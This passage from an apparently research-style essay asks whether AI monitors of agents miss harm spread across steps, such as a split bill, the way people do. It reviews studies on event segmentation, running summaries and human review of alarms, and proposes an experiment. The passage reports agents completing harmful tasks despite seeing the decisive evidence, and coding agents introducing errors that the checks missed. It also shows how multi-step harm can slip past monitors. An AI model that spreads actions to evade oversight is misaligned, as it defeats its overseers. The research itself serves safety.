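| Observer | What remains of the first payment | How the observer can miss the link |
|---|---|---|
| Person watching live | Whatever the person remembers | Forgets the payment or has no reason to recall it |
| AI model with the full record | The exact text | Gives the text too little weight or doesn't add up the payments |
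| AI model with sampled video | The payment form, if a frame caught it | Never received the frame |
| AI model with a running summary | Whatever the summary kept | Lacks the amount or bill number |

A person can keep only a few items in mind at once, while a model with the full record in its context can draw on any earlier part of it, even after a change of task. The difference is smaller when the person has a searchable log, since both can then go back to an earlier step if something prompts them to.

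A model that is shown only some frames of a video can make the same mistake as a person who forgets part of what they saw. Showing more frames would help if the model never received the payment form, but it wouldn't help a person who saw the form and forgot it.

A running summary is more like human memory, because it keeps the gist and loses detail. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) found that the loss depends heavily on which model writes the summary. One model summarised records of agents attempting hacking challenges, and another judged each agent's progress from the summary. The researchers compared these judgements with human ratings using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best pair of models scored 0.72. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, kappa was below zero whichever model judged them. A company can fix this kind of forgetting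 by using a different model to write the summaries, but it has no equivalent fix for a person's memory.

A model can also have the evidence and fail to act on it. Zhou and colleagues found that agents often reached the page with the decisive fact and completed the harmful task anyway. Other agents completed it because they never looked at the evidence. When the fact was in an extra email away from the agent's path, agents opened the email in at most 6% of runs and completed the harmful action in more than 92%. In the nine runs where an agent opened it, the agent stopped in eight. These agents were doing a task, and a monitor told to look for harm might behave differently.

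### Where people and models place event boundaries

Evidence that models divide activity into events as people do would support the third premise more directly. Michelmann, Norman and colleagues tested this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, in *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (2023). They asked it to copy out three stories and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. People had listened to the same stories and pressed a button at each boundary. One of the stories, the seven-and-a-half-minute *Pieman*, had 205 listeners.

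The researchers treated the moments when many people pressed the button as the consensus. They measured the share of sentence breaks at which a person or GPT-3 disagreed with that consensus, so lower numbers are better.

| Story | Average person | GPT-3 | GPT-3, asked for long events |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pieman*, first listening | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.230 |
| *Pieman*, second listening | 0.252 | 0.246 | 0.199 |
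| *Monkey in the Middle* | 0.302 | 0.249 | 0.187 |

GPT-3 was closer to the consensus than the average person, although the small difference at the second listening of *Pieman* was not significant with the ordinary instructions. But this measure favours anyone who marks few boundaries. The published distances imply that *Pieman* has 94 sentence breaks, of which 19 or 20 were consensus boundaries. Someone who marked no boundaries would be about 0.20 or 0.21 from the consensus, closer than the average person.

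The number of matches is more informative. When asked for long events, GPT-3 marked 14 boundaries in *Pieman*. By the same arithmetic, eight of them matched the consensus from the second listening, compared with about three expected from random placement. GPT-3 therefore agreed with people more than chance would explain, but far from completely. It also had the advantage of being able to read ahead before placing a boundary, which first-time listeners could not do.

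*Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that compared the event boundaries marked in video by people and by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In clips of about ten seconds, 85% of the boundaries Gemini marked matched a person's, but it found only 55% of the boundaries people marked. When a separate program first suggested possible boundaries, Gemini found 81% of people's boundaries, and 69% of those it marked matched a person's.

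For recordings several hours long, the program suggested boundaries and Gemini accepted or rejected each one. Ten people judged 100 of the same suggestions. Gemini's agreement with the majority, measured by kappa, was 0.39. Each person's agreement with the majority of the others averaged 0.42 and ranged from 0.25 to 0.53. Gemini's kappa was 0.72 on the 23 suggestions on which all ten agreed, so its disagreements with the majority were mostly on suggestions that also divided people.

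The program looks for moments when the images before and the images after differ more from each other than the images within each group do. It makes no predictions, yet on the short clips it matched people's boundaries better overall than Gemini did unaided. A process different from the one described in event segmentation theory can therefore produce boundaries similar to people's.

EM-LLM, a memory system for language models, is closer to that theory. Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*, designed it to divide text at points of surprise:

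surprise = −log P(next token, given the earlier tokens)

boundary if surprise > recent average + γ × recent standard deviation

Here γ sets how unusual a token has to be. The system then adjusts the boundaries so that the text within each event is more closely related, and stores the events. As the model processes new text, the system retrieves stored events that resemble that text, along with some of their neighbours.

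On three podcasts that people had segmented, boundaries based on surprise were closer to people's boundaries than fixed-interval ones were. Fountas and colleagues also cite evidence that some parts of language models favour items near each other in a text, much as people do when they recall a list. That pattern concerns distance, so it doesn't show that a change of task weakens the link between two steps.

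An ordinary model with the full record in its context doesn't store text by event, so EM-LLM is weak evidence about how most monitors work. Dividing text at points of surprise also made little difference to some results. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, EM-LLM averaged 51.3 on a set of long-text tasks, compared with 51.1 for a similar system that used blocks of fixed size. Even if a monitor used EM-LLM, storing payments as separate events might not hide that a bill had been split. When the system reads the third payment, it could retrieve the first two because they are similar, though it might retrieve payments to other suppliers instead.

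### Why agreement on boundaries says little about harm

Two observers could mark the same boundaries throughout the accounts agent's session even if only one of them added up the payments. For the long recordings, Gemini judged each boundary from about 40 seconds of video, so it could agree with people about boundaries without remembering anything earlier. The payments for a split bill, however, may be hours apart.

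None of these three studies asked people or models to find harm, or measured whether a model connects two steps less well when a boundary separates them. That measurement is needed to support the third premise. Using a model to mark boundaries could still save researchers work. *Neural Signatures of Engagement and Event Segmentation during Story Listening*, for example, used GPT-4 to mark the boundaries in its stories.

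### People who review the alarms

Human limits also matter even if AI models don't share them. When a person makes the final decision about an alarm, they may fail to stop harm that the monitor caught.

Hossain and colleagues compared four ways of presenting a request to reviewers, with 20 people in each group. Counting each refusal as an alarm gives these results.

| What reviewers saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Informedness | Typical time |
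|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 0.37 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 0.47 | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and a log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 0.55 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 75.8% | 14.2% | 0.62 | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Linking the steps may have helped further, but its plausible effect ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. If a monitor caught 80% of harmful requests and reviewers then recognised those requests at the rates in the last two rows of the table, the overall catch rate would be 54% with the log and 61% with linked steps. Reviewers might do worse in practice, because half the requests in the study were harmful and none of the workflows had more than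 12 steps.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that linking evidence can help AI monitors too. The researchers grouped related evidence from records of coding agents, then asked eight models which decisions a user should check. On records of real sessions, seven of the eight identified these decisions better than when they read the original record, though some of the gains were small. Linking evidence may help people by saving them the effort of reconstructing what happened, and models by removing some irrelevant text.

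People can also be confident when they are wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced errors the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the error.

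A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, and these were coding errors, not harm spread over several steps.

A better display can increase misplaced confidence. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that linked the task's requirements to the agent's record. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, while the confidence of people who accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. A clear but wrong explanation attached to an alarm might have a similar effect.

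Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found only moderate agreement on 125 agent actions (kappa = 0.52). Still, adding human review can work better than using a monitor alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a study in which sending only flagged cases to people raised the catch rate by about 15% at a 1% false alarm rate.

### An experiment to test the comparison

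Researchers could also run the test proposed earlier for people on AI models, using the same records and varying only the number of event boundaries between related steps. Suppose the accounts agent makes three payments towards one bill, with 18 other steps between each payment and the next. Those 18 steps consist of six from each of three unrelated tasks. The researchers could arrange them in three ways.

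| Arrangement of the 18 steps | Changes of task between one payment and the next |
|---|---|
| Six steps of a task at a time | 4 |
| Three steps at a time | 7 |
| Two steps at a time | 10 |

The record's length, the distance between payments and the content of the steps would stay the same. A separate group of people would need to mark the event boundaries, because observers might treat rapid switching as one long event, as film viewers often did with repeated scene changes.

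As in the earlier proposal, each record would have a harmless counterpart, with the bill or invoice numbers visible in both. Participants and models would receive the company's approval rule, but no hint about split payments, and would give each record a suspicion score. Some participants would see the steps once at a fixed pace, while others could search the record. Some models would receive the full record, while others would read it in parts with a running summary.

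If event boundaries make people miss the harm, informedness should fall as the number of boundaries rises, especially for people who can't look back. If the third premise is right, it should fall similarly for AI models. If informedness fell for people but stayed level for models with the full record, the analogy would fail for those models, even if they missed many split bills in every arrangement. The task would have to be moderately difficult, since scores near 0 or 1 would leave little room for a difference.

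A fall in both groups still wouldn't show that the cause was the same. To find out, the researchers could add a version that lists the earlier payments to the supplier, without comment, just before the third one. If the list helped people but not models, the people had probably lost track of the payments, while the models had failed to add them up or apply the rule.

The same design could test harm that depends on the order of steps, with a distance check and a flight booking as the related steps. The researchers would need about 160 independent judgements of harmful records in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 55%. They would probably need more if each person judged several records.
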